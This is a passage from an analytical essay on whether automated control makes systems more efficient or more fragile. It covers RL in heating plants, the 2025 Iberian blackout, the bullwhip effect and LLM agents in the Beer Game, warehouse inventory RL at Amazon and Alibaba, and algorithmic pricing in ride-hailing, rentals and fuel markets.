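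Another simulation shows a similar trade-off. *Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC* (Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) compared RL with model predictive control. Both cut electricity costs by about 17% relative to simple rules, but RL switched the chillers on and off more often. The comparison was unfair to RL because model predictive control was given perfect forecasts. Even so, the result suggests that much of the available saving comes from planning ahead, which doesn't require a controller that learns.

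Three days of testing in one research factory is weak evidence against RL. The researchers matched the demand for heat but couldn't start both tests with the same amount of heat in the tanks, which could plausibly explain the cost difference of 0.3 ct/kWh. The difference in temperature is harder to dismiss. Both tests were too short to include a change of season or a worn part, and a working factory would probably have other problems too.

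The difference from the Trane trials may have more to do with how the controllers learned. The Trane controller retrained every day on data from the plant it was running, so it didn't depend on a simulator that could be wrong. Its job was also easier because it didn't have to plan days ahead around electricity prices. But learning on a real plant is slow, at around 300 readings a day, and the experiments affect the occupants. Rawat considers reliance on accurate simulators one of the main limits on what RL has achieved so far.

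Darmstadt had a fallback controller too. If the temperature in the buffer tank left its safe range, the old rules took over until it returned. This kept a poor controller from becoming dangerous, but the tank could still run well below its target, which in production was 70 °C, because the fallback started only below 45 °C. A fallback also needs someone to maintain the old controller, and operators who still have the skill to take over if it fails.

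### Does tuning for one disturbance worsen another?

Even with perfect sensors and an exact model, a feedback controller can't suppress every disturbance. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, derived a limit in the 1940s. Let *S*(*ω*) be the size of a disturbance's effect with the controller divided by its size without it, for disturbances that swing at frequency *ω*. A value of 0.1 means that the controller removes 90% of the effect, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. For a system with no unstable parts, Bode's sensitivity integral is

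∫₀^∞ ln |*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0.

The logarithm is negative where the controller reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the negative and positive areas must cancel. Suppose a temperature controller cuts all swings slower than one cycle per hour to a tenth of their size, and the valve and sensor are too slow to have any effect above four cycles per hour. The controller must then amplify swings between one and four cycles per hour by an average factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. If the engineer retunes it to cut the slow swings to a hundredth, the factor rises to 100^(1/3), or about 4.6. If the plant is unstable without control, the integral is positive, so the same reduction requires more amplification.

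Bode's integral applies to a linear system that doesn't change over time, reacts only to its measured output, is stable with the controller running and responds weakly enough to very fast signals. Temperature and voltage controllers often come close to meeting these conditions near their normal operating points. The conditions don't hold when a valve is already fully open or when a controller uses a weather forecast to act before the heat arrives. The amplification may also be harmless if disturbances at those frequencies are rare. The result is therefore a good reason to test a tightly tuned controller on faster disturbances, but it doesn't prove that all optimised plants are fragile. It also doesn't bear directly on rare breakdowns or the energy savings in the Trane trials.

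In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), Jean Carlson and John Doyle described a model in which a forester plants trees on a grid where sparks are more common in some places than others. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it, so the forester leaves gaps as firebreaks. The layout that saves the most timber on average has dense trees, with firebreaks concentrated where sparks are common. Sparks in those places burn few trees, but a spark where they are rare can burn a huge area.

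Similar arithmetic applies to backup equipment. Suppose a factory expects 81 power cuts and one flood per century and has 10 units of protection to divide between the two risks. Each event costs £1 million divided by the number of units assigned to that risk. The cheapest split is nine units for power cuts and one for floods.

| Units for power cuts and floods | Average yearly loss, as expected | Average yearly loss if floods become as common as power cuts |
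|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | £100,000 | £900,000 |
| 5 and 5 | £164,000 | £324,000 |
| 7 and 3 | £119,000 | £386,000 |

The cheapest split saves 39% compared with an even one if the forecast is right, but loses almost three times as much if the forecast is wrong. Requiring at least three units for each hazard would cost only £19,000 a year and remove most of the extra risk.

Carlson and Doyle's result comes from a model and depends on a designer who optimises for particular hazards. Real plants are often less finely tuned because engineers add safety margins, some of which regulators require. The danger grows when software can keep reducing those margins because nothing has gone wrong recently.

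### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that it was Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage. The report is the official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids. The 49-member panel included someone from Red Eléctrica, Spain's operator, but experts from Austria and Hungary led it.

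Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that a power line does both. It produces an amount proportional to the square of its voltage, which stays fairly constant, and absorbs an amount proportional to the square of its current. When a line carries less current, it absorbs less reactive power, so the voltage rises.

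Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Bialek attributes the first episode to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second was slower, with power swinging between the Iberian Peninsula and eastern Europe. Operators damped the swings by following an agreed procedure, which included reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. These steps also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

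| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First swing, at 0.63 cycles per second |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second swing, at 0.21 cycles per second |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several regions disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
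| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Counting smaller plants, the grid lost more than 2.5 GW in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

Most wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When large plants cut their output by about 500 MW after 12:32, they also absorbed less reactive power, just as the grid needed them to absorb more to hold the voltage down. Their combined effect was to push the voltage up, even though each plant's controls did what the rules required.

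Protective equipment then made things worse. It disconnects a generator when the voltage gets high enough to cause damage, which makes sense for the plant's owner, but each disconnection removed more reactive power absorption and raised the voltage for the remaining plants. Some plants had protection set to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. These settings protected the owners' equipment at the expense of everyone else on the grid.

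Spain's grid also had very little margin between the highest voltage it allowed and the voltage at which some generators could disconnect. Its 400 kV grid was allowed to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe, and some generators were required to stay connected only up to 435 kV.

The last line of defence is software that disconnects some customers when the grid's frequency drops, which happens when generation falls short. It worked as designed in both countries. But disconnecting customers reduced the load on the lines and removed still more reactive power absorption, so Bialek concludes that it drove the voltage higher. The software's designers had prepared for a power shortage, but this failure was a cascade of excessive voltage. That fits Carlson and Doyle's pattern of strong protection against the expected hazard and weak protection against another, although nobody had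 optimised Spain's defences in the way their model assumes.

Several causes had little to do with automation. Operators had to manually switch on the shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. When the voltage began its final climb, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to add the rest. Some conventional power stations supplied less voltage control than the rules required and faced no financial penalty. According to pv magazine, operators also couldn't see in real time how far the generators fell short.

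Regulation was also slow. According to EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), Red Eléctrica had identified the problem and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

The panel also rejected the popular explanation that the grid had too little inertia. Inertia, which comes from the heavy rotating machines in conventional power stations, slows changes in the grid's frequency. In the panel's simulations, even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, but more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. None of the main causes the panel identified involves software that learns.

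The panel recommends more automation in some places, including automatic switching for the reactors and voltage control by renewable plants. It also wants operators to check that protection settings suit the grid as a whole. Portugal already required its renewable plants to help control voltage, and Bialek notes that the country had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse brought down its grid.

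Grids could hardly work without automatic control. Supply and demand have to match every second, and operators could not phone hundreds of power stations quickly enough to keep the two balanced. Governors on generators raise or lower output as the frequency drifts, voltage regulators adjust the generators' magnetic fields, and relays isolate a damaged line in a fraction of a second, usually before customers notice. In continental Europe, automatic reserves are meant to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW within 30 seconds.

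The failures that grid control prevents are harder to quantify than a blackout, because nobody counts them. UKERC reports one or two major outages a year worldwide, on grids with all kinds of energy sources, and judges that operators mostly keep their systems secure. In April 2026, Britain's grid ran for half an hour with 98.8% of its generation from sources classed as zero-carbon.

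## Does automated ordering make supply chains steadier or more fragile?

Most supply chains, unlike a power grid, can easily store what they handle, so a shop can sell from its shelves for days after a delivery fails. But stock can also cause instability, because a firm that decides to hold more has to order more than it sells. Procter & Gamble found an example in the 1990s with its Pampers nappies. Shops sold them at a fairly steady rate, but distributors' orders varied much more, and the company's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*. The company called this the bullwhip effect.

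### How a small rise in demand grows

The Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, reproduces the effect with four players, who run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three players decide how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain, and the fourth decides how many to brew. Orders and deliveries take time to arrive, the players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the usual version, customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

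Suppose each firm wants three weeks of expected sales in stock or on order, and each week moves its forecast a third of the way towards actual sales. At first, every firm expects to sell 4 cases a week and has 12 in stock or on order. When the retailer sells 8 in a week, its forecast rises to 5⅓ and its target to 16. It orders 8 cases to replace what it sold and 4 more to reach the new target. The wholesaler then receives an order for 12 cases instead of 4 and follows the same rule.

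| Firm | Order received | Extra stock wanted | Order placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Wholesaler | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Distributor | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Factory | 36 | 32 | 68 |

A rise of 4 cases at the till has become a rise of 64 at the factory. In the next round, the factory's figure drops to about 25. These swings occur even though nobody panicked or miscounted. Human players often do worse than this rule because they give too little weight to the orders they have already placed.

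Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, identified four causes of the effect that can occur even when everyone behaves rationally. One is forecast updating, as in the example. Firms also order in batches to save on paperwork and transport, so a supplier may receive no orders for three weeks and then a month's worth at once. They stock up during a discount and buy little afterwards. When a supplier rations a scarce product in proportion to orders, its customers order more than they need.

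Software can reduce batching by making orders cheap to place, but it could make some other causes worse. A program that revises its forecast every day may react to noise that a monthly review would average out, and a controller that has learned from rationing may order 200 units to get 100. The plain base-stock rule from the milk example does not amplify swings in demand. Its target stays at 60 cartons, so it orders exactly as many as the shop has sold. But the target doesn't adapt when demand really changes.

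### LLM agents against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with LLM agents. They showed each agent its own stock, unfilled orders and latest deliveries. Each case in stock cost $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer cost $1. The researchers compared the agents with 12 Georgia Tech cohorts totaling more than 100 students.

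In the best set-up, the agents also saw current customer demand and had a spending limit. Their average cost over 30 runs of a 20-week game was 652, which is 80% below the student average of 3,207. A few very bad games pull up the student average, even though the researchers excluded one team whose costs reached 208,920. The median team spent 1,735, and the best team spent 695.5, slightly more than the agents' average. It is unclear which small model achieved the result, because the text names Qwen-3 4B and a table lists Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.

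The choice of model mattered most. Without help, GPT-4o mini incurred more than twice the costs of the average student team, while its successor, GPT-5 mini, incurred a third less than that team. Two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules more than a quarter of the time.

Even the better models were erratic. The next table shows results from a longer, 25-week game. Long and colleagues ran it 30 times for each set-up, with the same demand and instructions. The figures for the spending cap come from the percentage changes they report.

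| Set-up | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after RL training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

A firm that tested GPT-5 mini once might see a cost near the average, then pay more than twice as much the next time, even if the market had not changed.

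### The agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect compares orders over time within one game. Long and colleagues define a second effect, the agent bullwhip, by comparing the same week across repeated games. Let *q*ₖ,ₜ be the order that firm *k* places in week *t*, with firms numbered upwards from the retailer. Agent bullwhip occurs when

Var(*q*ₖ,ₜ) > Var(*q*ₖ₋₁,ₜ) or Var(*q*ₖ,ₜ₊₁) > Var(*q*ₖ,ₜ),

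where the variance is across runs with identical demand. In other words, the agents' inconsistency grows either up the chain or from week to week. Both happened with Qwen-3 4B. The retailer's orders varied little between runs, while the distributor's and factory's varied widely, especially later in the game. Large differences remained even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the agents had created the swings themselves.

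A common way to make an LLM more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, and the swings persisted. They argue that the model has no stable rule for managing stock, so more answers repeat the same poor reasoning. Voting also doesn't help if the model is evenly split between two answers, such as 8 and 16, because the result is random however many answers the program collects.

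Whatever inconsistency remains then grows. In a simplified model of the chain, Long and colleagues show that each further firm multiplies the variance of orders by at least

Γ = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*²/(2 − *λ*),

where *θ* is the number of weeks of sales a firm wants to cover and *λ* is how far it moves its forecast after a surprise. With the values from the beer example, *θ* = 3 and *λ* = 1/3, Γ is 4.2. Now suppose every agent's target stock also has a random error with variance *σ*². The retailer's orders then have a variance of 2*σ*², because any excess this week reduces next week's order. The factory inherits the errors of everyone below it, and its variance is at least

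2*σ*²(1 + 4.2 + 4.2² + 4.2³) ≈ 194*σ*².

The factory's variance is 97 times the retailer's, so its swings are nearly ten times as large. If voting reduced *σ*² by 90%, all the swings would shrink, but the factory's would still be about ten times the retailer's.

An agent's instructions can also affect stability. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave LLM agents different attitudes to risk in a 24-period version of the game. Agents that prioritized avoiding shortages amplified orders the most, and those that balanced the cost of stock against the cost of shortages amplified them the least. A manager who tells an agent never to run out may therefore cause larger swings in orders to suppliers than one who tells it to balance both costs.

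### Spending caps and training

A spending cap prevents the largest orders. Long and colleagues limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand, which reduced Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45% in the 25-week game. In the shorter game, a cap reduced costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for the Qwen model. The researchers could set the cap easily because they knew in advance how much customers would buy. A real firm has to estimate this, and a cap based on last year's sales could stop it from meeting a surge in customer demand.

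The other remedy was RL training in groups of simulated games with random demand. The researchers scored each order by comparing its consequences with those of the orders the same firm placed in the same week of other games. After training, Qwen-3 4B's highest cost in 30 runs was 1,353, below the best student team's 1,582.5 in the 25-week game, although only seven teams played that version. Combining the training with a cap brought little further gain.

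All four positions trained one shared model, and each agent then acted on local information. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs, the chain performed worse than with no training. Long and colleagues conclude that training needs cost information from the whole system. But the best-performing shared version also based the reward for each order on the later cost to the firm that placed it, not the whole chain's cost. The difference is that the shared version pooled the firms' experience. The result is good evidence for training the firms together, but it doesn't show that they need a common reward. In practice, either approach would require independent companies to share data or adopt the same model.

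The choice of the Beer Game is a larger weakness than the use of students, since earlier studies found that experienced managers get similar results in it. The game has one product, one firm at each stage and a factory that never runs out of raw materials. Its demand pattern also appears in decades of teaching material, which may have been in the models' training data. A well-tuned base-stock rule would have been a more useful comparison than students, because most large firms would be replacing an ordering program.

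### Automated ordering in real warehouses

Field trials mostly test controllers that output a number directly, without an LLM. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial at Amazon. For 26 weeks, an RL controller ordered some of 10,000 products and Amazon's existing system ordered the rest. The RL controller held about 12% less stock, give or take 6 percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue.

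The researchers trained Amazon's method by replaying past demand and prices, on the assumption that Amazon's orders don't affect them. For days when a product was out of stock, they estimated demand from visits to its web page. They also assumed that suppliers always deliver in full, though they acknowledge in a footnote that buying more might work better in reality, because the extra stock would help when suppliers fall short. The trial used real deliveries, so its results are reassuring about ordinary shortfalls, but its 26 weeks may not have included a serious disruption. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method to perishable goods and to buying from two suppliers.

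Deep RL had a mixed record on standard inventory problems. Rawat notes that it matched strong conventional rules on some problems only after extensive tuning, and that specialised policies often beat it. In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) made it more practical at Alibaba by building in the base-stock rule. Their neural network sets the rule's target stock level for each product from sales, forecasts, promotions and other data. Since October 2025, the system has managed every product that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, across more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

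In Alibaba's July 2024 pilot, the average time that stock sat in the warehouse fell by 9.5 days, and stockouts fell slightly. Alibaba had picked those products because their stock was in bad shape, so some would probably have improved anyway. The wider rollout in April 2025 is more informative. Imported products sat for one day less, and domestic products for two days less, than in a simulation of the old system, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. The rollout had no randomised control group.

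Alibaba estimates that the change removed stock worth 350 million yuan and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. But if having less stock made one disruption per decade 133 million yuan more costly, the loss would cancel the savings. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but the system's training is poorly suited to revealing it, because Alibaba retrains the system on the most recent 90 days, using a model in which every order arrives in full after a fixed delay. An earlier version allowed for short deliveries, which were common during the COVID-19 pandemic.

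Both companies' main results concern their own stock and sales, so they don't show whether orders to suppliers became steadier, which is what matters for the bullwhip effect. Either company could check by dividing the variance of its orders for each product by the variance of that product's sales, and comparing the ratio before and after the change.

### The buffer that one firm doesn't need

An optimiser can choose the right stock for a firm and still leave too little for the firms that depend on it. Suppose demand for a part is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A missed sale costs the supplier 9 in lost profit, and an unsold part costs it 1. The supplier should keep adding stock until the chance that the last part is needed, times 9, equals the chance that it is not, times 1. This happens when stock covers demand with probability

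9/(9 + 1) = 0.90.

The supplier therefore stocks 100 + 1.28 × 20 ≈ 126. Now suppose each missing part also holds up a customer's production line and so costs the whole chain 99. The right probability is then 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99, and the right stock is 100 + 2.33 × 20 ≈ 147.

| Stock | Chance of a shortage | Expected cost to the supplier | Expected cost to the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 10% | 35 | 120 |
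| 147 | 1% | 47 | 53 |

If a cautious manager has been holding 147 parts, software that reduces the stock to 126 will cut the supplier's expected cost by a quarter. But the cost to the whole chain will more than double, and customers will bear most of the increase.

A contract could fix this. If the supplier had to pay its customer 90 for each missing part, each missing part would cost the supplier 99 in total, and the same software would choose 147. Many supply contracts do include penalties, though a supplier several steps up the chain may have no contract with the firm that a shortage hurts most. A minimum stock level would also work, but someone would have to set it for each part. Stock also isn't always too low for the chain as a whole. If a customer can easily buy the part elsewhere, a shortage may cost the chain less than it costs the supplier.

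### When one failure spreads

Real shortages harm firms further along the chain. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) found that when a major natural disaster in the United States hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. The damage was greatest when the supplier made specialised inputs, and it also reached the customers' other suppliers. These findings support the idea that a missing part can cost the chain more than its maker loses. They don't show how the two losses compare for any particular part, or how much of the harm extra stock would have prevented.

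Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, explain how a whole network can become vulnerable. In a simple version of their model, every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. A link to a supplier works with probability *x*, and a firm can produce only if it gets both inputs. In a very deep network, where every supplier also depends on suppliers, the share *r* of firms that can produce satisfies

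*r* = [1 − (1 − *xr*)²]².

The inner bracket is the chance that a given supplier fails to deliver, either because the link is broken or because the supplier can't produce. If links work 95% of the time, 99% of firms can produce. That share falls to 97% when links work 90% of the time, and to 86% when they work 85% of the time. Below about 84.4%, the only solution is zero, so production collapses throughout the network.

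Firms in the model can pay to make their links more reliable, but each considers only its own profit, although its reliability also benefits its customers and their customers. Elliott and colleagues prove that, over a range of moderate productivity, firms' own choices leave the network so fragile that a small shock to all links can make it collapse. Real networks are less fragile, since firms can draw on stock or find new suppliers. The model doesn't include automation, but it suggests a risk. If managers spend more on reliability than their own firms' profits justify, they help protect the network from collapse, and software that cut this spending as waste would make the network more fragile.

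In *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024), the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud suggests that pursuing efficiency may be incompatible with resilience. His model is a sandpile that grows steeper as grains land on it, until one more grain can set off a slide of any size. Competition might similarly reduce an economy's spare stock and capacity until small failures can spread widely.

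This claim is plausible for buffers that earn their owner nothing in a normal year, but it is too strong as a general rule. The conflict in the parts example arises because a shortage costs the supplier little, and it disappears when the supplier pays the full cost. The problem also predates AI, since manufacturers were cutting stock under just-in-time production long before they had learning controllers.

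### Cutting stock and risk together

The strongest argument against Bouchaud is that automation can improve forecasts. Suppose new software halves the uncertainty about demand for the part, cutting the standard deviation from 20 to 10. The supplier now stocks about 113 instead of 126, and its expected shortages also halve. The expected cost to the whole chain falls from 120 to 60. The supplier still holds less than would be best for the chain, but everyone is better off. The Amazon and Alibaba results fit this pattern, since stock fell with no detectable loss of revenue or rise in stockouts.

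A better demand forecast reduces only the risk that comes from uncertain demand. The stock a firm holds because demand is uncertain also protects it when a lorry breaks down or a port closes. Suppose average demand is 100 parts, and a better forecast lets a supplier cut its average leftover stock from about 27 parts to 13. If the parts keep and the next delivery fails completely, the supplier can meet 13% of average demand instead of 27%. A firm that improves its demand forecasts should therefore ask how much it relied on its old stock for protection against other risks.

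Sharing information along the chain can also help steady orders. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes Croson and Donohue's finding that, in experiments with people, sharing stock levels reduced the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it. With LLM agents, however, Long and colleagues found that information about stock levels helped little and often made the swings worse, whereas sharing current customer demand reduced costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. A five-week history with an analysis of volatility helped the older GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Firms that hand ordering to such agents would need to test which information steadies their orders, because data that helps a human buyer may not help an agent.

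## Do pricing algorithms make markets work better for buyers?

A seller that can't meet demand can order more stock or raise its price. A higher price makes some buyers wait or go elsewhere, and it may attract extra supply. When demand is weak, a lower price fills seats, rooms and flats that would otherwise stay empty. Software can change prices every few minutes, which should reduce shortages and waste. But software that tracks rivals' prices can also make it easier for sellers to keep prices high.

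### Surge pricing

Uber's app raises fares when and where requests exceed the available drivers, a practice known as surge pricing. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, describe how, if fares stay too low, few cars are idle and the app has to send drivers to distant customers. Drivers heading to a pickup can't carry anyone else, so idle cars become even scarcer.

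Suppose 100 drivers each make trips that last 15 minutes. If pickups take 5 minutes, each driver completes three trips an hour, and together they complete 300. If a surge in requests lengthens pickups to 15 minutes, each driver completes only two trips an hour, and the total falls by a third, to 200, just when demand is highest. A higher fare would put off some riders, but pickups would be shorter, so the same drivers could carry more people.

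Surge pricing also affects where drivers go. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* (Lu, Frazier and Kislev, 2018), research published by Uber, found that seeing the map of surge prices explained 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves.

*Who Benefits From Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) used Uber's data to model riders, drivers and the matching between them, then compared surge pricing with a uniform price whose level Uber could choose. It estimated that surge pricing raised total welfare by 2.15% of gross revenue. Riders gained 3.57%, while drivers lost 0.98% and Uber's current profits fell by 0.50%. On a $20 fare, that is a gain of about 71 cents for the rider and a loss of about 20 cents for the driver. Riders at all income levels benefited, and drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

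These figures depend on the model because nobody tested uniform pricing in practice. Castillo's 2020 draft, which used data from Houston, put the total gain at 3.53% and the riders' gain at 6.97%. The published estimates also show gains, but much smaller ones. The comparison takes Uber's market power as given, so it doesn't show whether the average fare is competitive.

### Rents that follow demand

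An algorithm from RealPage, a property software company, recommends rents for nearly one in four multifamily rental units in the United States, according to the White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). Managers can reject the recommendations but reportedly accept 80% to 90% of them.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in up to 37,216 buildings across 50 metropolitan areas. They used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to identify which management companies had adopted pricing software and when. They compared adopters' buildings with others of similar quality in the same metropolitan area.

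During the recession of 2008 to 2010, adopters charged lower rents than non-adopters and had fewer empty flats. During the recovery, from 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty flats. A company might adopt the software because its buildings are already doing unusually well or badly. To address this, Calder-Wang and Kim also predicted each building's adoption from how common the software was in the other cities where its manager operated, and found the same pattern.

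The recession result is good evidence that the software responds to demand, because a program that only helped landlords raise rents would not have cut them. Landlords without the software seem to have adjusted slowly. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that these landlords' markups over cost were about 1.5 times the most profitable level in 2009–2011 but only 0.7 times that level in 2016–2019.

More efficient pricing does not always benefit buyers. Renters gain when rents fall in a slump. In a boom, economists can call a faster rise in rents efficient because it leaves some flats free for newcomers who are willing to pay for them, but a tenant who renews a lease just pays more.

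### How prices can rise without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and sell 10,000 litres a day between them. Drivers always choose the cheaper one and split evenly if the prices match. If both stations charge 10 cents a litre above cost, each earns €500 a day. If one cuts its price by a cent, it gets all the customers and earns €900 that day. The next day, the other station cuts its margin to 2 cents, the first matches it, and both stay there, earning €100 a day each. Neither gains by going lower, because selling all 10,000 litres at a margin of 1 cent also earns €100.

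Whether the first cut pays depends on patience. Let *δ* be the value today of €1 earned tomorrow. Keeping the high price is worth 500/(1 − *δ*) in total, and cutting it is worth 900 + 100*δ*/(1 − *δ*). A station does at least as well by keeping the high price if

*δ* ≥ (900 − 500)/(900 − 100) = 0.5.

If both stations are patient enough, each can keep its price high without talking to the other, because it expects the other to retaliate if it cuts. Economists call such a price supracompetitive, meaning it is higher than one-shot competition would produce. High prices aren't inevitable, since two patient stations that start at 2 cents may also stay there.

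Faster reactions make high prices easier to sustain. Suppose each station values tomorrow's profit at 90% of today's, perhaps because it expects conditions to change soon. If its rival checks prices daily, *δ* is 0.9 and the high price can last. If the rival checks only once a week, a station that cuts its price keeps all the customers for seven days, so *δ* falls to 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 and cutting is more profitable. High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers, because each has a smaller share to protect and more customers to win. With four stations, *δ* has to be at least 0.76 for the high price to last.

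### Learning, matching and sharing

A pricing program can learn to retaliate on its own. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that their simulated sellers reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs punished price cuts and then returned to the high price.

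This result depends on the learning method. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one gets every sale. After 10 million rounds, prices were close to cost in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve an algorithm called UCB. When both firms used UCB, prices stayed near the ceiling. Algorithms that saw only their own results needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near cost. At one price change an hour, even 100,000 rounds would take over 11 years.

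Software can also raise prices without learning anything. Brown and MacKay showed in 2023 that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, all sellers' prices can rise. The fast seller's program commits it to a fixed rule for responding to rivals. Suppose one of the petrol stations installs a program that matches any price cut within minutes. If the other station cuts its margin from 10 cents to 9, it wins almost no extra customers and earns €450 a day instead of €500. Price matching therefore keeps prices up, because the other station has no reason to cut, however impatient it is.

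Competing sellers may also buy price recommendations from the same company, which can pool their private data. For a single building in Calder-Wang and Kim's study, a 1% rise in rent typically reduced demand by about 3.3%. If all the buildings in the data raised rents by 1% together, demand fell by only about 1.3%, because fewer renters had a cheaper building to move to. A program that used the second figure to advise each landlord would recommend higher rents than one that used the first.

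RealPage's formula is secret, so Calder-Wang and Kim looked for its effects. They found that in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same pricing program, the buildings using it charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Faster responses to demand alone can't explain this, because they would move rents and occupancy in the same direction, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods could explain it.

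To account for landlords' costs, they estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. With those estimates, any theory of how landlords set rents implies a markup, and subtracting the markup from the rent gives an implied cost. If the theory is right, unexplained changes in that cost should be unrelated to how much competition the building faces from similar ones nearby. For 2009 to 2017, the theory that users of the same program maximised their joint profit fitted the data significantly better than the theory that each landlord maximised its own. This was true of both leading programs, RealPage's YieldStar and its rival at the time, Lease Rent Options (LRO). They found no significant sign of coordination between the users of one program and the users of the other.

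The estimated cost to renters in 2019 was about $25 a month per flat, or under 2% of the average rent in the ten cities. Across 4.2 million flats, that is $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year (the paper's figure is $1.5 billion). If RealPage, which bought LRO in 2017, had fully coordinated the users of both programs, the estimated cost would have been $53 a month per flat.

A modest effect is plausible, since 79% of the renters who left a building in the data moved to housing the data didn't cover. According to an analysis in the trade publication PYMNTS, a nearly full building also can't take many of a rival's tenants, so landlords have less to gain by coordinating.

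It's also unclear how the markup arises. Someone might have designed the program to maximize landlords' joint profit, but a program that underestimates how readily renters leave would also recommend high rents. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a newer draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), tries to separate collusion from the effects of shared information, which can change rents even when each landlord pursues only its own profit.

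### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence on separate sellers comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. For *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues had detailed price data but no list of which stations used the software. They therefore looked for structural breaks (sudden, lasting changes) in several markers of algorithmic pricing. For example, a station that abruptly starts changing its price many more times a day has probably installed a program. Most of the breaks came around the time the software spread.

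Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. An owner might buy the software because a new housing estate has brought in customers, and the estate could raise margins by itself. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters as an instrument, meaning something that makes a station more likely to adopt but has no other effect on its margin. A decision that headquarters makes for the whole brand is unlikely to depend on one housing estate.

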